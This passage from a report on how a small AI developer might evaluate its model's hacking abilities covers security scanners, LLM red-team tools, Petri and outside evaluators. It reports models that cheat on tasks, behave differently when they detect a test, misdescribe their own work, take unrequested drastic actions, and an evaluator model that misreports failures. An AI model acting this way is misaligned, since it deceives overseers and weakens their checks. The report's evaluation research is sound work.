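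The scanners were still worth running. The static scanners found 823 flaws, 822 of which no other method found. A team that relied only on people would have missed those 822, including many severe ones. The choice of scanner also mattered, because the commercial static scanner found 58 injection flaws, in which a program treats hostile input as a command, while the free one found none.

Only some scanners deserve their reputation for false alarms. Elder and colleagues judged just 20 of the static scanners' 962 alerts to be false, but 2,597 of the 2,862 alerts from one dynamic scanner were false. A single rule caused 2,484 of those false alarms. Someone who spotted the pattern could have switched that rule off, although they would also have lost its 53 genuine alerts. A beginner might have read the first hundred alerts, found no genuine ones, and given up on the scanner.

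### Do developers act on the warnings?

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company. All 20 thought static scanners were useful. But false alarms and the way the scanners presented their warnings put them off, and all but one had struggled to understand the results. One developer read a warning about a line of code and still wanted to know why the line was bad and what to write instead.

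These were experienced programmers, and the scanners covered ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. The company's engineers could have the same trouble with a hacking test. They may understand all of Inspect's code but not know what to conclude about their model from a failed attack.

Dependabot avoids much of this difficulty because its warnings come with a repair. Three studies measured how often developers accept its security fixes:

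| Study | Projects | Share of security fixes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* | 2,904 | 65% |
| *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) | 1,823 | 74–76% |
| Mohayeji and colleagues | 978 | 57% |

The rates differ partly because the studies covered different projects and different versions of Dependabot. In all three, developers accepted most of the fixes, usually within days.

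A much larger study had less encouraging results. *Managing Software Component Quality with Automation* covers almost two million JavaScript packages and 476,738 cases in which a package relied on a component with a known flaw. Packages that used Dependabot resolved these cases 60% faster than others, but still took a median of 82 days. If "60% faster" means 60% less time, a similar package without Dependabot would have taken about 205 days. The smaller studies timed fixes that developers accepted, often in active projects, while this one also includes neglected packages, where a flaw can go unfixed for months.

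Developers still have to review a ready-made fix and check that the new version works with the rest of their software. Mohayeji and colleagues found that projects with automated tests accepted more fixes, probably because their developers worried less about breaking something. In a survey of 131 developers for *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, 73% agreed that they prioritized security fixes. Yet the projects took an average of three to eight days to accept a security fix, compared with less than two days for a routine update. The developers may have decided that some of the flaws did not affect them, such as those in components they used only while writing the software.

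Some developers don't use the free tools at all. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) checked 9,165 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found a Dependabot configuration file in only 1,529, or 17%. Dependabot can send security fixes without this file, so the share that receives them is probably higher. Even so, 86% of codebases contain at least one open-source component with a known flaw, according to a report by the software company Synopsys cited in *How Quickly Do Development Teams Update Their Vulnerable Dependencies?* (2024).

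### Do free services make organisations safer?

CISA offers free scans of internet-facing systems to organisations that sign up. For its *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, it examined nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022. Security Boulevard's *CISA Cites Modest Progress in Reducing CVEs* (2023) reports that the average number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit fell by almost 20%. But the number of services that attackers can use to get in, such as remote access to office computers, fell by 1% or less.

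The organisations may have made more progress on known flaws because an administrator can usually fix these by installing a patch. To close off remote access, an administrator has to find out who relies on it and give those people another way to work. A scanner can detect the open connection but can't make these arrangements.

Enrolled organisations that run critical infrastructure continued to improve, cutting their average time to fix a flaw from 60 days to 30 in the two years to August 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The number enrolled nearly doubled meanwhile, to 7,791, so some of the change may reflect who joined. New members cannot explain the earlier 20% fall, because CISA looked only at organisations that had already enrolled. But neither result has a comparison group. Patching may have improved everywhere, and organisations that sign up for a free scan probably care more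 about security than those that don't.

Google provides a similar service, OSS-Fuzz, for important open-source software. Since 2016, it has fed these programs large amounts of unusual input to see what makes them crash, and developers have fixed thousands of security flaws as a result. Google supplies the computers and the testing software, but someone who understands the program usually has to write the code that connects it to the tests.

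In both cases, an expert organisation runs the tests and keeps them up to date, and the user mainly has to act on the results. This is more like having an outside evaluator than downloading Inspect. If AISI ran hacking tests on a small developer's model and reported the results, the developer would not need to build a sandbox or choose a scaffold, but would still have to decide how to respond.

AI systems can now do more of the repair work too. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran until August 2025, automated systems found and patched many of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software. This could help small teams that cannot write their own patches. But a flaw can remain for a long time even when a patch exists, as the median of 82 days for Dependabot users shows. Developers will also need quick and reliable ways to check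 AI-written patches if the patches are to save as much time as they could.

### What software has that AI models lack

Dependency scanning relies on a system that specialists have built over decades. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw its own number, so people know they are discussing the same one. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using factors such as how easily an attacker can reach it and how much damage it allows. When a patch is also available, a scanner can give a beginner precise instructions, such as to install the next version of a component because the current one has a flaw rated 9.8.

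AI evaluation has no catalogue with the standing of CVE, but parts of one seem feasible. CVE works because every copy of a given version of a program has the same flaw, and every copy of an open-weight model is also identical. If specialists showed that GLM-5.2 could complete a certain attack once someone had removed its refusals, they could record the result and the test conditions. A company building on GLM-5.2 could then look up that record. It would still have to test its own version, since further training can add abilities, but the record would be a better reference point than a score from the model's launch announcement.

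A severity score would be harder to create for models than for software, where scanners already give inconsistent ratings. In the OpenMRS study, static scanners rated 233 alerts about forged web requests as at least "high". A dynamic scanner reported the lack of protection against such requests as one problem and rated it "low". Elder and colleagues put the 233 flaws in their "less severe" group because each one posed little risk. The OpenMRS team also told them that error messages revealing its source code were a low priority, since anyone can already read the code. A scanner would need a threat model to account for that. The severity of a model's hacking score depends even more on context, including how the company releases the model.

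The biggest difference is that a hospital can protect itself by patching its server, but a company that publishes an open-weight model that is good at hacking can't make attackers install a safer version. The attackers choose which version to run, and they will not install an update that makes the model worse at attacking hospitals. Dependabot's success is therefore weak evidence of what a small developer could do after releasing a dangerous model. It is better evidence of how quickly potential victims might patch the flaws that such a model exploits.

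Software is also easier to test than AI models because a website normally responds the same way to a scanner as to a customer, whereas an AI model may detect a test and behave differently.

Web scanners and hacking tests both miss things, although scanners are known for false alarms. In the photo-website study, one scanner produced up to 317 false alarms in a single scan. Another produced none but found only three of the 16 flaws. Developers can check a false alarm, but the report doesn't show them the flaws a scanner missed. A clean scan and a low hacking score therefore call for the same caution, because the scanner may never have reached the faulty page and the hacking test may not have drawn out all of the model's ability.

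### Scanners for language models

Garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo come closest to being security scanners for AI. All three are free, but they demand different amounts of work from the user:

- **Garak**, from the chip company NVIDIA, works much like a dynamic web scanner. It sends a model large numbers of prepared prompts, such as a forbidden request disguised in code, and programs called "detectors" decide whether each answer counts as a failure.
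- **PyRIT**, from Microsoft, is more of a toolkit for people who already know how to attack AI systems. They can combine a component that disguises prompts with one that adapts to the model's replies over a long conversation and another that scores the result.
- **Promptfoo** is aimed at developers who build products on top of AI models. The user describes the product, and Promptfoo generates attacks to suit it and grades the responses, often with a judge model.

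The three scanners mainly test whether an outsider can make a model or product break its rules. The outsider might try to get harmful instructions, extract private data or hide commands in a web page the model will read. These are serious risks for a hosted service. If the company sold access to its coding model, its engineers could run garak and find weaknesses that would embarrass the company or endanger its customers.

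For an open-weight release, a scanner that tests whether a model agrees to harmful requests, not whether it can carry them out, can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one model agrees to write attack code but produces code that doesn't work, and another refuses every request but could hack expertly once someone had retrained it. The scanner would pass the second model and fail the first, although the second is the dangerous one. The engineers could reduce this problem with a test that runs the code, but then they would need targets, a sandbox and the other parts of a hacking evaluation.

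It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has worked. A web scanner can check whether the text it entered comes back unchanged, but a language-model scanner has to interpret an answer that could be worded in many ways. A detector that recognises only English refusals could count a refusal in Chinese as a successful attack. Judge models handle varied wording better, but someone still has to check their results by hand.

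Testing a model against known attacks also proves less than checking software for known flaws. If Dependabot reports that a project has moved to a patched version, the project has normally removed the flaw. But a model that refuses a well-known trick prompt may have learned to reject only that wording, and may still comply with a slightly different one. Because a free scanner's attack prompts are public, a developer could also train on them, deliberately or by accident. This would improve the model's score more than its resistance to new attacks.

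### Students with a scanner

The people in these studies mostly used scanners to find or fix flaws. The company's engineers also have to decide whether a product is safe enough to release. A small classroom study comes closer to that decision. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) asked 22 university students to judge "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. A skill contains written instructions and settings, and sometimes a small program.

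The researchers prepared three skills, each with a harmless program and a risk outside that program. One saved reminders about students' assignments. Its program only extracted the reminders from a file, but its instructions had the agent add them to the skill's instruction file. Text from an assignment could therefore change how the agent behaved in later sessions. A second skill let the agent act without asking permission each time, and a third kept the agent running after the user had finished work.

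The students inspected each skill and wrote down whether they would approve it, require changes or reject it. They then ran a free scanner called Agent Audit, compared its warning with their own notes and made a final recommendation. The reminder skill, for example, only needed to save the reminders in a different file.

All the students had taken an introductory security course and knew how to review code. When they found nothing wrong with a skill's program, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe. They had checked the part they understood and had not thought enough about what they were allowing the agent to do. The company's engineers could easily make a similar mistake, for example by checking carefully that Inspect had run without errors but never asking what a criminal could do with the model.

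Eleven students answered surveys before and after the exercise. Ten said the scanner added something to their own inspection, such as the exact line to look at or a risk they had missed. One student had seen the setting that kept an agent running but had not realised what it meant until reading the scanner's explanation. In class, some students used the warning to question their first recommendation, while others merely repeated it.

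The students also became more confident. Before the exercise, six of the eleven agreed that they could decide what should happen before someone installs a skill, and afterwards all eleven agreed. But Wen and colleagues did not collect the worksheets, so they cannot say whether the students' decisions improved. An instructor also guided the students through the exercise, so the researchers cannot separate the instructor's effect from the scanner's.

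The exercise was also easier than real life. The scanner gave exactly one relevant warning for each skill, so the students never had to deal with false alarms or risks the scanner had missed. A harder version could include both, and the researchers could compare the students' first and final recommendations with an expert's. The same design would work for Inspect, with participants using hacking results to decide whether to release a model instead of using scanner warnings to decide whether to install a skill.

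## Can written guides, AI assistants or outside evaluators supply the missing judgement?

Unlike the students who reviewed the add-ons, the company's two engineers have no instructor, but they could read an official guide, ask an AI assistant or pay an outside evaluator. Each of these can supply some judgement, as long as someone at the company can recognise bad advice.

### What the official guides leave out

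In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software can mark. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, such tests may be particularly useful to organisations that, like the company, are short of time, expertise or resources. The draft covers everything from choosing an objective to analysing and reporting the results.

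The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft in its July 2026 guide, which is the source of the rule about dividing up the challenges. The guide is mainly for outside evaluators, including newcomers, who run tests made by other people.

Much of its advice is practical. For example, a model on a tester's own machines may perform badly because of a software bug or because someone has compressed its parameters to save memory, so the network recommends comparing a few early scores with published ones. The engineers can do this for GLM-5.2 but not for their own model, which has no published scores. A fault in their own model's setup would be harder to notice and would make the model look safer.

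The network also lists what its guide does not cover. The middle column of this table applies the list to the company.

| Left out | Why the company might need it | Other guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting results | To decide what a nine-point lead over GLM-5.2 means | NIST's draft covers part of this |
| Building new tests | To test whether the model can trick an employee into revealing a password | The network names none |
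| Tests of AI agents | To run the hacking challenges | NIST's draft, METR's example protocol and two research papers |
| Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards | To find out whether customers can get past the refusals | The network names none |
| Expert assessment of specialised work | To judge whether the model's attacks are any good | The network names none |
| Tests of behavioural tendencies | To find out whether the model fakes its results | The network names none |
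| Uplift studies | To measure how much the model helps a criminal | A paper from RAND, a US research organisation |
| Open-world evaluations, an emerging kind of test | To see how the model copes with real-world tasks | A 2026 paper by Kapoor and colleagues |

The company needs almost everything on this list. It could follow the guide perfectly and still have most of its hard decisions left to make.

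### Not yet written, or impossible to write?

Some of these gaps will probably close. The network says that it may cover the missing areas in later publications, and NIST expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. In August, NIST published its draft method for designing an assessment from scratch, which covers some of what the network had left out a month earlier. Parts of interpretation are easy to write down too. An engineer can learn from a page of instructions how to calculate a paired interval, or that a broken tool may be the reason a model had no successes.

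Other gaps exist because nobody knows what to write. The network describes measuring unspoken evaluation awareness as an open line of research. It also leaves open two of the first questions that two engineers with two weeks would ask: which of its practices an evaluator with few resources should put first, and whether a version of a test that needs fewer resources counts as good practice.

A guide can also give correct advice that only an expert can follow. The network tells evaluators to check that a benchmark's difficulty suits its purpose, and to draw on threat models and subject expertise when the benchmark measures the danger only indirectly. An engineer who has never broken into a computer network can agree with this advice and still choose puzzles that have little to do with real attacks. Longer instructions would help with the cases their writer had foreseen. In biology, the most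 useful instructions may also be too dangerous to publish.

Experts still disagree about what belongs in a guide. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST's draft pays too little attention to reliability. The researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The same agent often succeeded at a task once and failed at it the next time, or failed when someone reworded the request. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report how severe failures are as well as how common.

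How much this matters to the company depends on the danger. A customer whose files the model might delete needs to know about rare, severe failures. A criminal who can try an attack 50 times is hardly deterred when most attempts fail, so a model can be dangerous even if it is too unreliable to be useful to customers. The engineers need their own threat model to decide how to use the researchers' advice.

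### Giving the guide to an AI assistant

Following a guide takes time, but an AI assistant can read one in seconds. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud business tested how much this helps. They asked AI models to write evaluations for 20 AI agents, including a trip planner, a hotel-search assistant and a program that extracts information from medical documents. The models had to decide what to measure and then write the code to measure it.

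Each agent came with two requests, a vague one that just asked for an evaluation and one that named a goal, such as checking that the program had extracted the right medical terms. So each method produced 40 evaluations. The researchers counted an evaluation as usable if its code ran at the first attempt and gave meaningful results. Code that scored everything as zero or ran on invented data did not count.

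These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Method | What the AI had to work with | Usable on the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | The agent's code and transcripts, but no tools | 17.5% |
| Coding assistant | The agent's code | 60% |
| Coding assistant | The agent's code and transcripts | 35% |
| Coding assistant that plans first | The agent's code and transcripts | 30% |
| EvalAgent, which also plans first | The same, plus packaged knowledge about evaluation | 65% |

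The paper's summary highlights the rise from 17.5% to 65%, but the 17.5% comes from a model that answered a single prompt and could not run or correct its code. The rise from 30% to 65% better measures what the packaged knowledge adds, because the coding assistant that scored 30% had the same tools as EvalAgent and also planned first. The assistant that saw only the agent's code produced 24 usable evaluations, close to EvalAgent's 26. But some of the assistant's evaluations ran on stand-in data, so they revealed little about the agent's actual behaviour.

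The packages contain step-by-step instructions, reusable code and a way to look up current software documentation. Without the documentation, EvalAgent's success rate fell from 65% to 20%, mostly because the code used out-of-date names and commands. With the documentation, a single software setting caused nine of the 14 remaining failures, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing it would raise the rate to 87.5%. Much of the improvement therefore came from getting the code to work, and the company's engineers could have fixed many of these faults themselves.

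The packages also improved the choice of what to measure. Without them, asking the assistant to plan first mainly produced more code. It wrote an average of 12 measures per agent, compared with 1.4 for EvalAgent, and many of its measures covered things like speed, which do not show whether an agent did its job. It scored the trip planner by searching its answers for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" earned as much credit as a detailed plan for a visit. For a careers adviser, it wrote a 1,031-line plan that called for expert ratings from 1 to 5, then wrote code that looked for keywords instead.

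Three human experts compared EvalAgent's work with that of the assistant that planned first. They preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of comparisons and called 10.5% a tie. EvalAgent also did about as well with vague requests as with specific ones, so the packages evidently supplied some of the judgement that a user would otherwise need.

These were all ordinary quality tests, where a poor test may have only minor consequences, such as a disappointing holiday for someone using the trip planner. None of them tested whether an agent could help a criminal. A similar package for hacking would need an expert to write the threat models and explain what a genuine attack looks like.

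"Usable on the first run" would also be a weak standard for a hacking test. Suppose an assistant writes a test that runs without errors but stops the model after 2 million tokens. The model completes 12 of 100 challenges, when it could have completed 60 with a higher limit. The score meets the paper's definition of meaningful because it varies with the model's behaviour, but it would badly mislead the chief executive.

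### How Petri examines behaviour

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the work, but it tests for bad behaviour rather than dangerous abilities. The user describes a situation in ordinary language, in what is called a "seed instruction". For example, the company's engineers might ask Petri to find out what their model does when a customer with a deadline wants a program to pass an impossible check.

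An auditor model turns the instruction into a conversation. It plays the customer and invents files, tools and the tools' outputs. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else. The model under test responds as if the situation were real. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, so that people can read the most worrying cases first. Anthropic says that testing a new idea takes only minutes of a person's time.

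In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Some models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisation they worked for, even when the act was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic varied the scenario and found that models reported more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the organisation's leaders were involved. Someone had to notice the odd cases and think of variations that might explain them, because the judge's scores alone would not have explained the behaviour.

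Anthropic called the pilot "both very provisional and extremely valuable". It warned that 111 scenarios could not cover many unusual situations, and that using current AI models as auditors fundamentally limits what the tests can find. A transcript of a model lying is still evidence that it lies, regardless of its average score. Anthropic found Petri most useful when people read the transcripts carefully alongside the scores.

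To make the tests harder to recognise, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that checks each of the auditor's moves and has the auditor rewrite any that seem unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the old seed instructions and added 70 new ones. With both the filter and the rewritten instructions, recent Claude models said less often that they were being tested, with a median fall of 47.3%. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to have fallen too but has no firm evidence of how much.

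When Anthropic's researchers made the scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because they had hidden the temptations so well among routine material that some models never noticed them. A beginner who compared only the scores could have reported that the models were behaving better.

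The scores also have no absolute meaning. If the engineers add ten scenarios that tempt a model to lie, its deception score will probably rise even though the model has not changed. They can use Petri to compare two models on the same scenarios, but a deception score of 0.02 does not mean that a model lies to 2% of customers.

Anthropic made three main changes in Petri 3.0:

- **Separate parts.** Users can adjust the auditor and the target independently.
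- **More realistic settings.** An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and scaffold that the model would have in real use.
- **Deeper tests.** Petri now works with Bloom, another free Anthropic tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in much more depth.

Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, which helped build Inspect Scout, so that people will not see its results as favouring one developer. Petri is now a major part of AISI's tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

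Realistic tests may matter more with the newest models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, an online post by peralice (2026), reports a quick experiment in which models could cheat on a task. Adding one line that called the task a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, and the author calls the findings very tentative.

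If the company sold access to its model, it could learn a lot from Petri, since customers would want to know whether a coding assistant lies about its work. If it released the weights instead, Petri would not address the danger from a gang that can retrain the model. Petri also leaves the choice of scenarios to the user. Anthropic's researchers spend most of their development time thinking up a wide range of behaviours and situations. The seed library gives the engineers a good start, but its writers did not have this company's customers in mind.

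### Can one AI check another's work?

An assistant that wrote the test could also run it and explain the results. But leading models still make research mistakes that a careful person would catch. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and judged the models by the standards it applies to its staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

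*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. One of its mistakes was to set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Almost the same mistake could have ruined the company's first hacking test. A company that relied on GPT-6 Astra might have received a well-written report that a dangerous model was weak.

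The best models met 65% of Epoch's requirements in October. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. In research tasks, they tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings.

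Other research suggests that models are better at designing studies than at deciding what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Political science differs greatly from AI safety, but the company also needs to choose the right questions. An assistant might design a good test of hacking without recognising that tricking employees is the more likely danger.

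An assistant can still help the engineers by explaining a transcript line by line, pointing out that an attack merely flooded a server, and suggesting explanations for an unexpected score. It probably knows far more about hacking than they do. Models are also improving quickly, and Epoch dropped one task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But the engineers may not be able to tell a good explanation from a confidently stated mistake. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In its experiment, the best AI-designed training methods achieved only 15% of the improvement from a method that people had recently invented.

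The engineers could have another AI check the assistant's work. If the assistant misses 20% of serious faults and the reviewer independently misses 20%, together they would miss only 4%. If the reviewer is the same model with the same blind spots, they could miss nearly 20%. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which makes a model a poor judge of its own report. The engineers should at least use an AI reviewer from a different company.

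Zhou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a reviewer, with their three experts. It agreed with the majority about which of two evaluations was better in 39 of 40 cases. But the experts usually preferred EvalAgent's work, so a reviewer that always chose EvalAgent would also have agreed with them most of the time. Claude matched the experts 97.5% of the time on whether the measures were relevant but only 50% of the time on which plan was better. The researchers attribute the lower figure to plans being subjective to judge, although the experts largely agreed with one another overall.

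People can also be wrong to distrust an AI judge. In peralice's tests, AI graders correctly flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The author skimmed the transcripts and at first thought the graders had bugs, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work seemed honest, but the numbers in those descriptions did not match those in its code. The engineers should therefore check a disputed case against the commands and files rather than rely on the tested model's account of them.

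They can also test the assistant by deliberately breaking a copy of the hacking test. For example, they could cut the token budget to a tenth or disable a tool, then ask the assistant why the scores fell. If it blames the model's lack of skill, they have learned not to rely on its explanations. If it finds every fault, they have some reason to trust it, but only with the kinds of fault they planted.

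### Hiring an evaluator

An outside specialist can supply knowledge that the engineers couldn't verify if it came from an AI assistant. Evaluators seldom publish their prices, so this table assumes a specialist charges $2,000 a day. The amounts of work are also estimates.

| Arrangement | Work | Approximate cost | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional advice | One specialist for two days | $4,000 | A check of the threat model and the most puzzling transcripts |
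| Outside evaluation | Two specialists for four weeks | $80,000 | A hacking test with expert elicitation and a written report |
| Embedded evaluator | One specialist for three months | $120,000 | Someone who works inside the company and can test the model throughout its development |

Occasional advice is the best value if the engineers have already run the test. In two days, a hacker could correct an unrealistic threat model and read the transcripts that the engineers could not explain. Two days is too short to repeat the elicitation, so the hacker would have to rely on the engineers' work and might not discover that an important method was missing.

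A full evaluation costs five times as much as the engineers' own two weeks of work, and the company may struggle to find a good evaluator. The best-known ones mostly work on the most capable models. The International Network wrote its guide partly for organisations that are only starting to offer evaluations, and had to explain basic points such as keeping the final questions separate. A company that hires an evaluator therefore can't assume it is getting an expert. Even experienced suppliers make mistakes, as Anthropic found when a partner's tests left its models connected to the internet.

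An evaluator who wants more paid work from the developer also has a reason to please it. The developer could reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance to publish the report whatever its findings, and by having its outside director, rather than its chief executive, choose the evaluator.

An evaluator embedded with the engineers can see much more, because they can read internal messages about a strange result, test early versions of the model and ask why a safeguard failed. METR, for example, could say much more about automated research at Anthropic once it had more internal data.

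Embedded evaluators depend on the company for access and may come to share its assumptions. They might also hesitate to stop a release that their colleagues have worked on for months. A contract could let evaluators report directly to the outside director and publish their disagreements after removing trade secrets.

A 30-person company that releases one model a year has little use for a full-time evaluator. Several small developers could share one, perhaps through a trade association, and each would benefit from what the evaluator learned at the others. They would have to trust the evaluator with their secrets, but companies already trust shared lawyers and accountants with theirs.

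### Paying strangers to compete

Prizes can attract people whom a small company could not hire. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests in March 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, arranged for AI agents to compete against human teams and offered $7,500 in prizes for the first contest.

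That contest had 20 challenges and 403 registered teams. Palisade used earlier results from one of its own agents to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half the challenges. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best agent came 20th, in the top 5% of all teams and the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge. Palisade's staff were experts in hacking with AI, but they greatly underestimated what other people's agents could do.

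The second contest was harder for AI, with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 teams. The best agent solved 20 challenges and finished in about the top 10%. Palisade's best agent solved only five, because about two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines, which it was not designed to do. If Palisade had been the only tester, this fault in its scaffold would have looked like a limit of AI.

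The prize money is a poor guide to the cost. The team behind the winning agent had spent about 500 hours developing it, which is about $50,000 of work at the $4,000 a week that the company's engineers cost. But one competitor spent only 17 hours adapting existing software and also solved 19 challenges in the first contest. A sponsor can benefit from work that people have already done for other reasons, but cannot choose who takes part. Palisade invited nine startups that sell AI hacking tools, and none accepted.

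The company would have to change this format to test its own model. Contestants in Palisade's competition could use any AI they liked, so their results showed what AI in general could do. The company would need to have every contestant use its model, and also GLM-5.2 for comparison. It could not hand out the weights, because a contestant might publish them. It would instead have to host a version that does not refuse to hack, which would be risky if strangers could use it against real targets. A small contest among people the company had vetted would be safer but would draw on fewer ideas.

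A low score in such a contest would prove little, because the competitors might have lost interest or spent their time on GLM-5.2. Contests also suit hacking better than some other dangers, since a company could not sensibly offer a prize for the best plan to make a virus.

### Being an intelligent customer

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects any company that runs a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for work it contracts out. The operator can hire contractors for specialised safety work, but its own staff must know what work the site needs, specify it, supervise it and judge whether the result is good enough. The operator remains responsible for safety whoever does the work. It also keeps a record, called a nuclear baseline, of the posts and skills it needs to run the site safely.

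The 30-person company would need to give an evaluator a more specific request than "Is the model safe?" One of its engineers would need to write something like this: "Remove the model's refusals, give it at least two scaffolds and 50 million tokens per attempt, and find out whether it is better than GLM-5.2 at breaking into small-business systems." To write this, the engineer would need a threat model and some understanding of elicitation, but would not need to know how to break into those systems.

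To supervise the work, the engineers would check that the sandbox was offline and that the evaluator was testing the right version of the model. To judge the report, they could ask a few questions:

- How did the score change when you raised the token budget?
- Which failed attempts did you read, and why did they fail?
- Did you put the same effort into GLM-5.2?
- What result would have changed your conclusion?

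The engineers would also have to recognise a poor answer, such as "The score was stable" from an evaluator who tried only one budget. The written guides may help the company most here, since an engineer can use the network's guide as a checklist for someone else's work.

A reasonable minimum might be one engineer who has run several evaluations and can judge the quality of other people's, a specialist in each serious danger who can be reached at short notice, and a director who can stop the release. The need for specialists depends on the model. The company needs a hacker because its coding model is close to the best available for download, but it may need only a short conversation with a biologist. A company that trained a strong general-purpose model would need regular help from both.

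This minimum is less secure than a nuclear operator's. Nuclear engineers can compare a contractor's calculations with established codes, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure reliability and what a small team should do first. A regulator can inspect a nuclear operator and challenge its staffing. Nobody does this for a small AI developer, so the company could call itself an intelligent customer without knowing whether it has enough expertise to be one.

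Before hiring anyone, the company could run a simple test of its two engineers. A specialist could give them several evaluation reports, some sound and some with a planted fault, such as a token budget so low that 22% of runs ended without an answer. If the engineers accept the faulty reports, the company needs more help than a contractor's report can provide.
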